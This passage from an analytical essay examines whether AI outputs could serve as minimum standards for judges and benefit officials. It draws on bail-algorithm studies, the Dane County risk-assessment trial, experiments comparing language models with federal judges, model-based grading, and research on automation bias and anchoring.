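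Suppose that in 10 per cent of claims a decisive fact that is missing from the file comes out at the hearing. In those claims the AI is right half the time and the official 95 per cent of the time. To keep the same overall averages, the AI must be right in about 94 per cent of the remaining claims and the official in about 84 per cent. If the official decides the claims with a missing fact and the AI's answer stands in the rest, accuracy is 94.5 per cent. The official only has to recognise that the file lacks something important, and nobody has to know whose answer is right. The official will sometimes mistake irrelevant details for important information, but if the official overrides the AI for this reason in another 10 per cent of claims, accuracy falls only to about 93.4 per cent.

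### Consequences for the two floors

An outcome floor works better if it accepts some reasons for departing from the AI's output more readily than others. If a referee reports that the claimant could not stay seated during the hearing, and the file does not mention it, the referee has information the AI lacked. But a referee who departs only because they read the same file differently is, on these figures, more likely to be wrong than right. Heavy sanctions for every departure would discourage both referees equally and keep the office's accuracy near 90 per cent.

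Under a performance floor, an office that reached 90 per cent accuracy by copying the AI would have no incentive to improve. The floor is also a poor way to judge individuals, because the agency needs a reliable count of errors and a small sample of one official's decisions doesn't provide one. Suppose an auditor checks 50 decisions by each official and requires 45 to be right. An official who matches the AI's 90 per cent accuracy would fail about 38 per cent of the time through bad luck, while an official who is right in 85 per cent of cases would pass about 22 per cent of the time. Luck matters much less when the audit covers thousands of decisions from a whole office.

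The auditor must also be able to find out which decisions were right. This seems easier for bail, where the defendant later either comes to court or doesn't, than for the many legal questions that have no observable outcome. Even for bail, two obstacles make the true error rates hard to measure.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30. If 14 of those released commit a new offence, anyone can count those 14 releases as mistakes. Detaining someone who would not have offended is also a mistake, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so a judge who detained all 100 would have no visible mistakes. The judge in this example could have made anywhere from 14 to 44 mistakes.

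The problem of selective labels arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. An auditor can check a decision on a benefit claim by sending the claimant to another doctor, but can't do anything comparable for a decision to detain a defendant, because the defendant was never released. The AI's record is incomplete for the same reason. If the AI would have released 10 of the 30 detained defendants, nobody knows how those 10 would have behaved.

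The other obstacle is omitted payoffs, which are aims of the decision that the outcome measure leaves out. A judge might release a woman because she is the only carer for two small children, despite a 35 per cent chance that she will miss court. If she does miss court, her release counts as an error in the data, although the judge may have known the risk and thought it worth taking. Researchers can see the judge's choices but not how much weight the judge gave to the harm of detention.

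The share of correct predictions can also be a misleading measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5 per cent of arrested people reoffend, a formula that clears everyone is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random person who offends than to a random person who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools, which means the tools rank roughly three pairs in ten incorrectly. A good AUC doesn't show that a tool ranks defendants better than the judge does, or how high a risk justifies detention.

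### Judges of differing leniency

Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues partly addressed the problem of selective labels in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail hearings in New York City. Judges there received cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, leaving 80. Because all 90 were actually released, their behaviour is on record, and the researcher can compare the algorithm's 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's group get into trouble, it chose the extra 10 to detain better than the strict judge did. The method cannot test the release of people whom every judge detained, because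 there is no record of how they would have behaved if released.

The algorithm did better than the stricter judges in this comparison. In a simulation of the whole caseload, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. For the simulation, unlike the leniency comparison, the researchers had to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges detained some of them because of unrecorded warning signs, the simulated gains are too large.

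Kleinberg and colleagues also tried to account for omitted payoffs, which are aims other than court attendance that judges may have pursued. Their simulated rule reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could do so while narrowing racial disparities in detention. This makes it less likely that the judges were accepting lower court attendance in order to reduce crime or racial disparities. It can't rule out aims that the data don't record, such as keeping a parent with a child.

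The economist Ashesh Rambachan, also using data from New York, asked whether judges' choices could be explained by their private information and a consistent view of how bad each kind of mistake is. To test this, he had to assume that certain facts about defendants affect the risk of misconduct but not how much the judge minds a mistake. On that assumption, he estimated that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this figure is a minimum, the other judges may make such mistakes too. But it doesn't support a rule that treats every judge as worse than an algorithm, and a judge who makes systematic mistakes may still do better than a poor algorithm.

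The minimum standard would also depend on which algorithm set it. Kleinberg and colleagues used a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Most risk tools in use are simpler, older formulas. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one agency using advanced machine learning for this purpose, Pennsylvania's parole board. The New York results therefore show what a court might gain from a good algorithm, but not necessarily from the tool it already has.

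### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested one of the simpler formulas on real decisions. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published an analysis of the trial in 2023. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) to compare the judge alone, the judge with the formula, and the formula alone. They analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40 per cent of those enrolled, and describe the results as interim.

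At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go free before trial without depositing money, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail-scoring formula developed by Arnold Ventures, uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

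Chance determined whether the judge received the PSA in a given case, with equal odds. The design assumes that defendants did not know whether the judge had it, so that the recommendation could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. The trial's designers could compute the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it. In a preprint of the same study, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the number of agreements and disagreements in each half of the trial:

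| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both choose signature bond | 54.1% (510) | 57.3% (543) |
| Judge chooses signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% (195) | 17.1% (162) |
| Judge chooses cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% (89) | 7.4% (70) |
| Judge and PSA both choose cash bail | 15.8% (149) | 18.2% (173) |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

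Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The judge still went against about a quarter of the recommendations. Overall use of cash bail hardly changed, going from 25.2 to 25.6 per cent, which suggests the PSA mainly affected which defendants had to pay.

#### Whether the judge became more accurate

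Because of selective labels, nobody can count the defendants who received cash bail needlessly in either half of the trial, but randomisation makes it possible to estimate how the PSA changed that number. Apart from chance differences, both halves contain the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is needless. So if correct signature bonds are 2 percentage points more common in the half with the PSA, needless cash bail must be 2 points less common there.

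The judge agreed with the PSA more often, but Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found no significant effect of the PSA on the judge's accuracy. The total error rate did not change significantly, and neither did the rate of needless cash bail or the rate at which people given signature bonds went on to commit new crimes. The preprint has the same null result for missed court dates and new violent crimes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a very small sample is not the obvious explanation.

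Under the narrow definition of accuracy used in these results, cash bail is correct if the defendant would have offended when released on a signature bond. But some defendants would miss court whatever the judge decided, and imposing cash bail on them achieves nothing. Imai and colleagues earlier tried to separate these defendants from those whose misconduct the judge could prevent, although this requires stronger assumptions about unobservable behaviour.

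#### The formula and a language model on their own

No part of the trial let the PSA decide alone, so the comparison with the judge can only produce a range. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison is unaffected. In the 195 cases where the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA would have required cash, the trial recorded how the defendant later behaved. The uncertainty comes from the 89 cases where the judge required cash and the PSA would not have. The PSA would have made 89 errors that the judge avoided if all of these defendants would have offended with a signature bond, and the judge made 89 errors that the PSA would have avoided if none would have. On this simple count, the difference between their error rates could fall anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Data from the other half of the trial narrow the range, because there the judge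 gave signature bonds to more of the people whom the PSA would release.

The ranges were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would impose needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The difference in new crimes after a signature bond was generally not significant. The PSA's total error rate was clearly higher for violent crime, but the comparison was less certain for other outcomes.

Which decision-maker is better then depends on how much a needless cash bail matters compared with a missed offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues express this as a cost:

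cost = missed offences + *w* × needless cash bail

Here *w* is the harm of one needless cash bail relative to that of one missed offence. For new crime, the data favour the judge when *w* is at least 1.78. Below that the result is ambiguous, and the data do not favour the PSA at any value from 0.01 to 100. A county that wanted to use the PSA as a minimum standard would first have to make a political choice about the value of *w*.

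The same study tested Meta's Llama 3, a language model now more than two years old. Ben-Michael and colleagues told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the 12 facts about each defendant that the PSA uses, and asked for a binary answer followed by an explanation. Llama 3 also imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, both overall and in every subgroup by race and gender.

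The result is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable. Llama 3 also received only a short list of facts, without the police report or an account of the hearing, so it could not use a language model's main advantage over a formula, the ability to read such material. A newer model given the same 12 facts might not do much better, because they may contain too little information. The instructions were to require cash if the risks were "too high", with no definition of that threshold, so the model's harshness may partly reflect a low threshold rather than a poor ability to tell defendants apart.

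The same caution applies to the PSA and helps to reconcile this trial with the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm and the judges at equal rates of detention, but in Dane County the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36 per cent of defendants and the judge required it for about 25 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence against those recommendations, but weaker evidence that the underlying scores rank defendants badly.

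#### What a floor would have done in Dane County

The judge could ignore the PSA, so the trial did not test an AI floor. According to the trial's tables, if the judge had followed the PSA's recommendation in every case decided without it, the cash bail rate in those cases would have risen from 25.2 to 36.5 per cent. An outcome floor based on the PSA would therefore have made bail decisions harsher, with no demonstrated gain in accuracy.

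A one-sided floor might require the judge to justify cash bail only where the PSA recommended a signature bond. It would apply to the 89 cases (9.4 per cent) in which the judge imposed cash bail despite that recommendation. Nobody knows what those defendants would have done on a signature bond. A county could adopt such a floor because it prefers to err towards release, but this evidence doesn't show that the floor would reduce mistakes.

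Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the data to estimate when the judge should follow the PSA. Under their cautious rule, which requires strong evidence that the PSA does better than the judge, the judge should follow it only when the defendant has fairly high risk scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, as well as a warning for violence. Even the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA's recommendation reduced the estimated error rate by only about one percentage point. A minimum standard limited to extreme cases would therefore be defensible here, but it would achieve little.

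Results from one county and one formula may not hold in other courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research and find that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results, and that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores. Researchers still know little about whether those overrides are good ones, though sentencing in Virginia offers some evidence.

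### How few tools have a published evaluation

Dane County is unusual in having such evidence. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, written for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, Sargeant (2026) mapped 45 AI tools that British courts, agencies, advice organisations and companies use or are developing for the justice system. The tools are mainly for civil, family and administrative justice, and many do support tasks such as transcription or scheduling, so only some could supply a benchmark output. Sargeant found a public evaluation for only 7 of the 45 tools, and for only 5 of the 27 that are live. Government bodies conducted 3 of the 7 evaluations, all on government tools, academics conducted 3, and a vendor commissioned 1. Some organisations may have tested their tools privately, but claimants and courts cannot check those tests.

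The published evaluations mostly measure staff's estimates of how much time a tool saved and whether they liked its output, neither of which would help to set a minimum standard. Sargeant found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system affect the people whose cases go through them. She also notes that legal data rarely contain correct answers against which to score a tool, because a past judgment records what a court decided, not whether the decision was correct.

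Human oversight is just as poorly tested. Developers of 17 tools say that a person reviews the output, developers of 10 indicate that nobody does, and for 18 it is unclear whether anyone does. No evaluation of a deployed British tool tests whether the review works. Setting a performance floor requires the error rates of both the tool and the official who uses it, and neither is public for most of these systems.

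An average could also hide large differences between groups. Sargeant describes an Australian study of Smart Assist, a tool that sorts requests for free legal help by area of law. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.671 overall but only 0.540 for older people, and the gap remained even in the areas of law it handled best. She found no British study that breaks down a justice tool's performance by group. If an agency used such a tool as its benchmark, an office could match the tool's average and still serve older claimants as badly as the tool does.

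Randomised trials can provide better evidence even without perfect data. Citizens Advice, a network of British advice charities, built one into Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for its advisers. Each request went at random to either Caddy or a human supervisor. Six local offices now use the tool, and a national rollout is planned for 2026. However, only selected results have been published, in a government blog post that omits the sample size and method. Results from a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot for people with housing problems, are expected in spring 2027.

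## Measuring legal reasoning that has no agreed right answer

An auditor can check many bail decisions against later events, but not a ruling on what "unable to work" means. The man with the back injury either gets his benefit or doesn't, and neither outcome shows whether the referee read the statute correctly.

Capps (2025) casts doubt on the common idea that the law sometimes "runs out" and leaves the judge without an answer. But even if every legal question has a correct answer, an auditor cannot look it up and must compare the decision with something else.

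The auditor can compare a decision with doctrine, meaning the result that a careful lawyer would derive from the statutes, rules and precedents. The auditor can also check whether other judges agree with it, either colleagues who decide the same file or an appeal court that reviews the decision. A third method is to ask experts to grade the quality of the opinions, ideally without knowing who wrote them.

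Suppose two referees decide the back injury claim, and an old appeal ruling favours the strict reading, under which anyone who can perform the tasks is able to work. One referee refuses the claim in a long opinion that applies the ruling and discusses the doctor's note. The other pays in a single page, because no employer would keep a man who has to lie down several times a day. The auditor might find the following:

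| Yardstick | Invented finding | Better opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The appeal ruling favours the strict reading | Refusal |
| Other judges | 14 of 20 referees given the same file would pay | Payment |
| Expert graders | 7 of 10 experts prefer the fuller opinion | Refusal |

The experts' preference may have little to do with the result. If the referee who paid had written the long opinion, the same experts might have preferred payment.

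### Federal judges and language models on the same cases

Two experiments show how far real judges' decisions can diverge from legal doctrine. The earlier one, Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each of 31 US federal judges received one of four versions, which differed in whether the lower court's decision fitted a precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed, a legally irrelevant factor.

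The precedent had no detectable effect on whether the judges affirmed the decision, but their affirmance rates differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

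Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also true of law students who had taken part in the experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one that applies legal rules and ignores other considerations.

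Doctrine does not clearly favour GPT-4o here. Spamann and Klöhn describe their precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been right and the model may have overrated it. The sample was also small, with about eight judges for each version, so a moderate effect of precedent could easily have gone unnoticed.

The later experiment has a clearer legal answer. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an invented lawsuit over a car accident, heard in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The accident had happened in one of those two states, and both parties lived in the other. Wyoming has a fixed rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a more open standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship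 to the dispute, here normally the parties' home state. The choice mattered because it could determine whether a cap on damages applied.

Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges. *Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up study to the GPT-4o experiment, gave the same case to newer models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, while the judges had followed it 52 per cent of the time.

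With only two possible answers, a coin toss would have followed the law half the time, but the judges were probably not guessing. In an earlier version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) report that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If the cap applied in half the versions of the case, a judge who always awarded full compensation would also have followed the law half the time.

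#### Error or discretion

These results may mean that the judges got the law wrong, or that they used discretion the law allows them. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but concedes that a judge applying a standard may legitimately reach a result that a surface reading of the doctrine would not suggest.

Comparing Wyoming with South Dakota helps distinguish the two readings. Wyoming's rule leaves almost no room for discretion, so if the judges were using permitted discretion, their departures should have been concentrated in South Dakota. They followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judges meant to apply South Dakota's standard tended to use the old place-of-accident rule instead, which looks more like habit than a considered use of discretion. Spamann and Klerman summarised their findings in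 a blog post, *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi 2023).

Sympathy doesn't justify the judges' decisions either. It had a large effect in the war crimes case but no detectable effect in the car accident case. If the judges who were lenient towards the sympathetic defendant thought this was a proper use of their discretion, they could have said so in their written reasons.

A better defence is that the test was unlike a judge's normal work. The judges had 50 minutes to decide, and federal judges ordinarily have law clerks to research such technical questions. These conditions explain the errors but don't excuse them, and they suggest that a benchmark output would be useful when a judge must work quickly without a clerk.

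Posner doesn't regard the models' consistency as a clear advantage. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which he pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. His explanation is that AI learns the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which leave out the experience and institutional pressures that shape real decisions. For a close call, he would rather have a human toss the coin, "so we can argue about it".

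An outcome floor based on GPT-5 would have required nearly half of the 61 judges to justify their choice. In Wyoming, this would have been worthwhile, because a judge who ignores a fixed rule ought to explain why. In South Dakota, the same requirement might have gradually turned an open standard into a fixed rule, if judges found it easier to adopt the model's answer than to defend their own view of which state mattered most. A legislature could avoid that effect by applying the floor only to questions that a fixed rule governs.

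### Law, justice and the wording of the instructions

Suppose the man with the back injury appeals against the refusal one day late because he was in hospital. The deadline has no exceptions, but turning him away seems unjust. Many people would weigh the deadline against the injustice and ask how late he was, why, and whether the delay hurt anybody.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found that language models do not balance law and justice in this way. Its six experiments used short invented cases to compare GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and produced about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

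Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, but they stayed far more rigid than the humans. All three models are now old, but the choice-of-law results suggest that their immediate successors were no less formalist, at least when told to apply the law.

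A benchmark output therefore depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. An agency that tells its AI to apply the Act would get a recommendation to dismiss the late appeal, and one that asks for a fair result would get a recommendation to hear it. An official who weighed both the Act and fairness would sometimes fall short of the benchmark whichever wording the agency chose. The benchmark also would not help an official who is unsure how much weight to give fairness, which is a case of the normative uncertainty that Cox describes.

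Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. Low noise is usually an advantage, but consistent models can still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes up and they can fully compensate the other side. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. An auditor who tested either model alone would find almost no noise. Lawyers have argued over this question for decades, and an agency that picked one of these models as its benchmark would adopt that model's answer, perhaps without noticing.

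### Expert graders

Experts can judge how well an answer is argued even when a question has several defensible answers. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked sixteen American law professors to write and answer 40 questions of the kind students ask in a contracts course. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which.

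The professors who judged the answers preferred the AI's answer 75 per cent of the time. They flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers as harmful to students, against 12.1 per cent of the answers by professors. The preferences were consistent across the professors judging, which is some evidence that they reflect a shared professional standard rather than individual taste. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, told Scottish Legal News (*Invitation to cheat*, 2026) that in law "two opposing arguments can both be good", and that the study was meant to test whether AI could meet lawyers' standard for a good argument.

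The result is good evidence about explaining law to students, but only indirect evidence about deciding cases. A tutor can explain both sides of a question without choosing one, but a judge has to choose. The professors also worked from short questions, without a file of disputed evidence.

The study also shows how demanding an expert-graded standard could be. The models performed about as well as the best instructor in the group. If the sixteen professors are typical, nearly all the teachers at a law school would fall short of a minimum set by the models' answers. Volokh's test requires a machine only to match the average performer.

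### Model graders

Having experts grade every decision in a large agency is too expensive, so researchers often use a second language model instead. Salinas and colleagues think this works well enough to extend their evaluation to more models. Two studies of legal judgments give less reason for confidence.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the court's summary of the facts, wrote an assessment, and predicted whether the court would find a violation. In such cases, the court asks in turn whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law authorised the interference, whether the interference had a legitimate aim, and whether it was proportionate to that aim.

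The researchers tried three sets of instructions. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's own and rated how comprehensively it dealt with each step. Three other language models rated the same reasoning. The results for the 22 cases that the students rated were:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Students' rating (out of 5) | Models' rating (out of 5) | Predictions that matched the court |
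|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format only | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| An expert's account of the four steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| The court's published guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

The best reasoning did not come with the best predictions. The gap between 82 and 77 per cent is a single case, too small to show that better reasoning makes predictions worse. Accuracy was also not a very informative measure here, because a program that answered "violation" every time would also have scored 77 per cent. The study does show that a respectable accuracy figure can be almost no guide to the reasoning behind it. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model's analyses had the right structure but were shallow.

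They also found that the model graders were consistent with one another but agreed only weakly with the students. On average, both groups ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order. Model graders might therefore help an agency choose between two prompts, but be a poor guide to whether a particular opinion is good enough, which the agency would need to know to apply an AI minimum standard to individual decisions.

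*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreement when it tested three models on the 2025 exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a fictional case. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, scored satisfactorily on the questions, but none passed the written part. They invented material, cited the wrong provisions and argued weakly.

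Those models are well over a year old, so their failure is poor evidence of what current models can do. The grading results are more worrying because the model graders' marks for the real exam often differed from the official committee's, even though the system's scores had looked satisfactory on the five past exams the researchers used to develop it. An agency that relied on such marks could have adopted AI answers as a benchmark when its own examiners would have failed them.

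Model grading may work better elsewhere. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes research co-authored by Posner in which AI grades for law school exams correlated highly with human graders' marks. An agency would have to check its model graders against its own experts on its own kind of case. This would be especially important if it used the models to compare human opinions with AI ones, since models can favour AI-written text.

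### Persuasion and stability

A judge should change position when one side has a good argument, but the result should not depend on which side could afford the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) examined how language models handle this tension. They needed questions on which competent lawyers disagree, so they used 15 appeal cases in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

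Several models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side. Other models then acted as the judge and received the facts and one argument from each side. The law and the facts stayed the same, so if the outcome changed when a stronger advocate argued one side, the advocacy caused the change. Across 20 set-ups of judge models, the quality of the advocacy influenced the decisions.

This matters for benefit claims, where the two sides seldom argue equally well. An agency might submit a polished memorandum while a claimant with a back injury sends half a page in his own words. If the memorandum sways the AI, the benchmark output will favour the agency, and an outcome floor will require the official to justify departing from it. Good advocacy sways human judges too, and researchers would have to give them the same cases and arguments to find out whether the models are more easily swayed. Earlier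 research that Suttle and Lillis cite found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade, so newer systems may be less susceptible.

The wording of a legal question can also change a model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and diverged from human judgments. This is compatible with Katz and Zamir's finding of low noise, because a model can answer the same question the same way every time but answer differently when someone rephrases it.

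An agency could test for both problems before it used an output as a benchmark. It could run the file several times, with the question reworded, the order of the arguments reversed and both sides' submissions rewritten to the same standard. If the recommendation changed, the official would not have to explain departing from it.

### What a reasons floor needs

A reasons floor applies to individual points, while most of these measures assess results or whole opinions. Expert graders could give an opinion four out of five even if it overlooks the doctor's note. To enforce a reasons floor, an agency has to know whether the point the AI raised accurately reflects the file, whether it could change the result, and whether the official's answer deals with it.

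The Strasbourg study comes closest to what is needed. Raina and colleagues compared the paragraphs of the facts cited by GPT-5.4 with those cited by the court. The overlap scored between 0.51 and 0.53, where 1 would mean that they cited the same paragraphs. So an official who answered every point in the model's assessment could have missed facts that the court relied on and spent time on others that it ignored. The figure is only a rough guide, because two different paragraphs may support the same point.

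Past appeals would allow a more direct test. An agency could collect 200 old files in which a claimant won on appeal because the official had overlooked a particular document. It could then give the AI each file as it stood before the appeal and count how often the AI raised that document. Suppose the AI did so in 180 of the 200 files, but listed 12 points per file. Officials would then have to deal with 2,400 points to catch 180 known omissions. Whether that is worth their time depends on how many of the other 2,220 points are also material, and people would have to check those by hand.

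Even a model that passed this test could not make officials candid about their reasons. The judges in the war crimes experiment could have answered every point an AI raised about the precedent and still decided as they did. A reasons floor can make an official consider the doctor's note, but the official may still decide the case out of dislike for the claimant.

### Hasday's proposal for proving a machine judge accurate

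In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) asks how anyone could show that a machine judge is more accurate than a human one. The simplest way is for everyone concerned to agree that it is. Hasday's example is baseball, where human umpires wrongly call about 8 per cent of pitches and even opponents of the automated system accept that it is more precise. Major League Baseball has used such a system to grade its umpires, which is close to using it as a performance floor.

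Even in baseball, accuracy depends on which standard is used. Under the written rules, a pitch that barely clips the bottom of the strike zone is arguably a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. A machine that applied the rulebook literally would count those calls as errors. The judges who departed from the choice-of-law rules could not even cite a settled custom of that kind.

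Where there is no consensus, Hasday proposes comparing trial judges and an AI by how often each matches the decisions of appeal courts. Suppose an appeal court upholds 80 of 100 trial decisions, so the trial judges matched it 80 times. If an AI that saw only the original record would have reached the appeal court's result in 85 of those cases, it counts as more accurate.

This is a sensible measure for an agency, because within a legal system the appeal court has the authority to say what the law is. But it favors the trial judges. Appeal judges know what the trial judge decided and often defer to it, so some of the 80 matches reflect deference rather than agreement. The comparison also leaves out decisions that nobody appealed. If claimants without lawyers rarely appeal, the AI could decide their cases badly without lowering its score. This resembles the problem of selective labels in bail.

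Hasday's remaining argument relies on how the machine decides, and starts from the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they make their errors independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. With 11 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. Hasday reasons that a machine that reproduced the majority decision of qualified judges could therefore be called more accurate than a single judge.

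The theorem also implies that when judges are more often wrong than right, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. If each of the 11 judges is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time. This is a risk in cases like the car accident. If most judges award full compensation where the law requires a cap, a machine that copies the majority will do so every time, and GPT-5, which followed the law, will be scored as the inaccurate one. The majority method therefore works only if judges are usually right about the kind of question at issue, and an auditor would want to find out whether they are.

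Hasday also imagines a society of machine appeal judges that deliberate with one another, and admits that this may be science fiction for now. Such a society has since become much easier to build, but it would be hard to make its judges independent of one another. Eleven copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority decision would be little better than a single copy's. Using different models would make the mistakes more varied, but on a question such as whether to break a contract, the majority would depend on which models the agency chose.

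## Automation bias and anchoring in medicine

Comparisons of an official's accuracy with an AI's usually assume that the two judge separately. But under an AI floor, the official will often see the AI's answer while deciding, which can change what the official looks for and concludes. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where clinicians have worked with machine advice for decades and researchers can often establish the right diagnosis.

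*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that separates errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine failed to detect it. Suppose the AI recommends refusing the back injury claim because of an examination report that belongs to another claimant. An official who refuses the claim without opening the report makes an error of commission. If the AI's summary leaves out the doctor's note and the official never looks for it, the official makes an error of omission.

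Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgment, and it doesn't require trust in the source. Suppose the official has to decide when the man's disability began, and the evidence fits any month from January to December. The official would have chosen September but settles on June after seeing "March" in the AI's draft. That could happen even if the official knew March was only a placeholder.

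People who follow wrong advice are not necessarily showing automation bias or anchoring, because they may be justified in trusting a better adviser. An official who always copies a more accurate AI will sometimes be wrong, but will make fewer mistakes overall than they would alone. The evidence of bias is stronger if people had information in front of them that should have changed their minds, or if they follow a poor AI as readily as a good one.

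### Anchoring among lawyers

In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand by throwing dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 9 chose a sentence of about eight months on average, and those who threw a 3 chose about five. Nobody could have mistaken the dice for expert advice, so trust cannot explain the difference. Experienced participants in this series of experiments were also influenced. A 2021 meta-analysis by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues pooled experiments on numerical legal decisions, such as sentences and damages, and also found an anchoring effect.

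These participants decided invented cases on paper, so the effect may differ in size in a real courtroom. Unlike a throw of the dice, an AI's figure usually contains some information, so an official who moves towards it may be acting sensibly. But the official can't tell how much of the movement comes from the information and how much from having seen a number. When an outcome floor specifies an amount or a sentence, an official who may already be anchored by the number must also justify departing from it. A reasons floor could avoid the problem by giving the official the AI's points and withholding its figure.

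### How a minimum becomes the place to stop

An official who has met a minimum standard is supposed to be free to do better, but has less reason to keep looking, especially when other files are waiting. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for evidence that would confirm it. This effect is reportedly strongest when the guidance is that a case is normal. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A busy benefits office with a good AI could easily meet all of these conditions. In medicine, fear of liability for departing from the system's guidance may add to the pressure to accept it.

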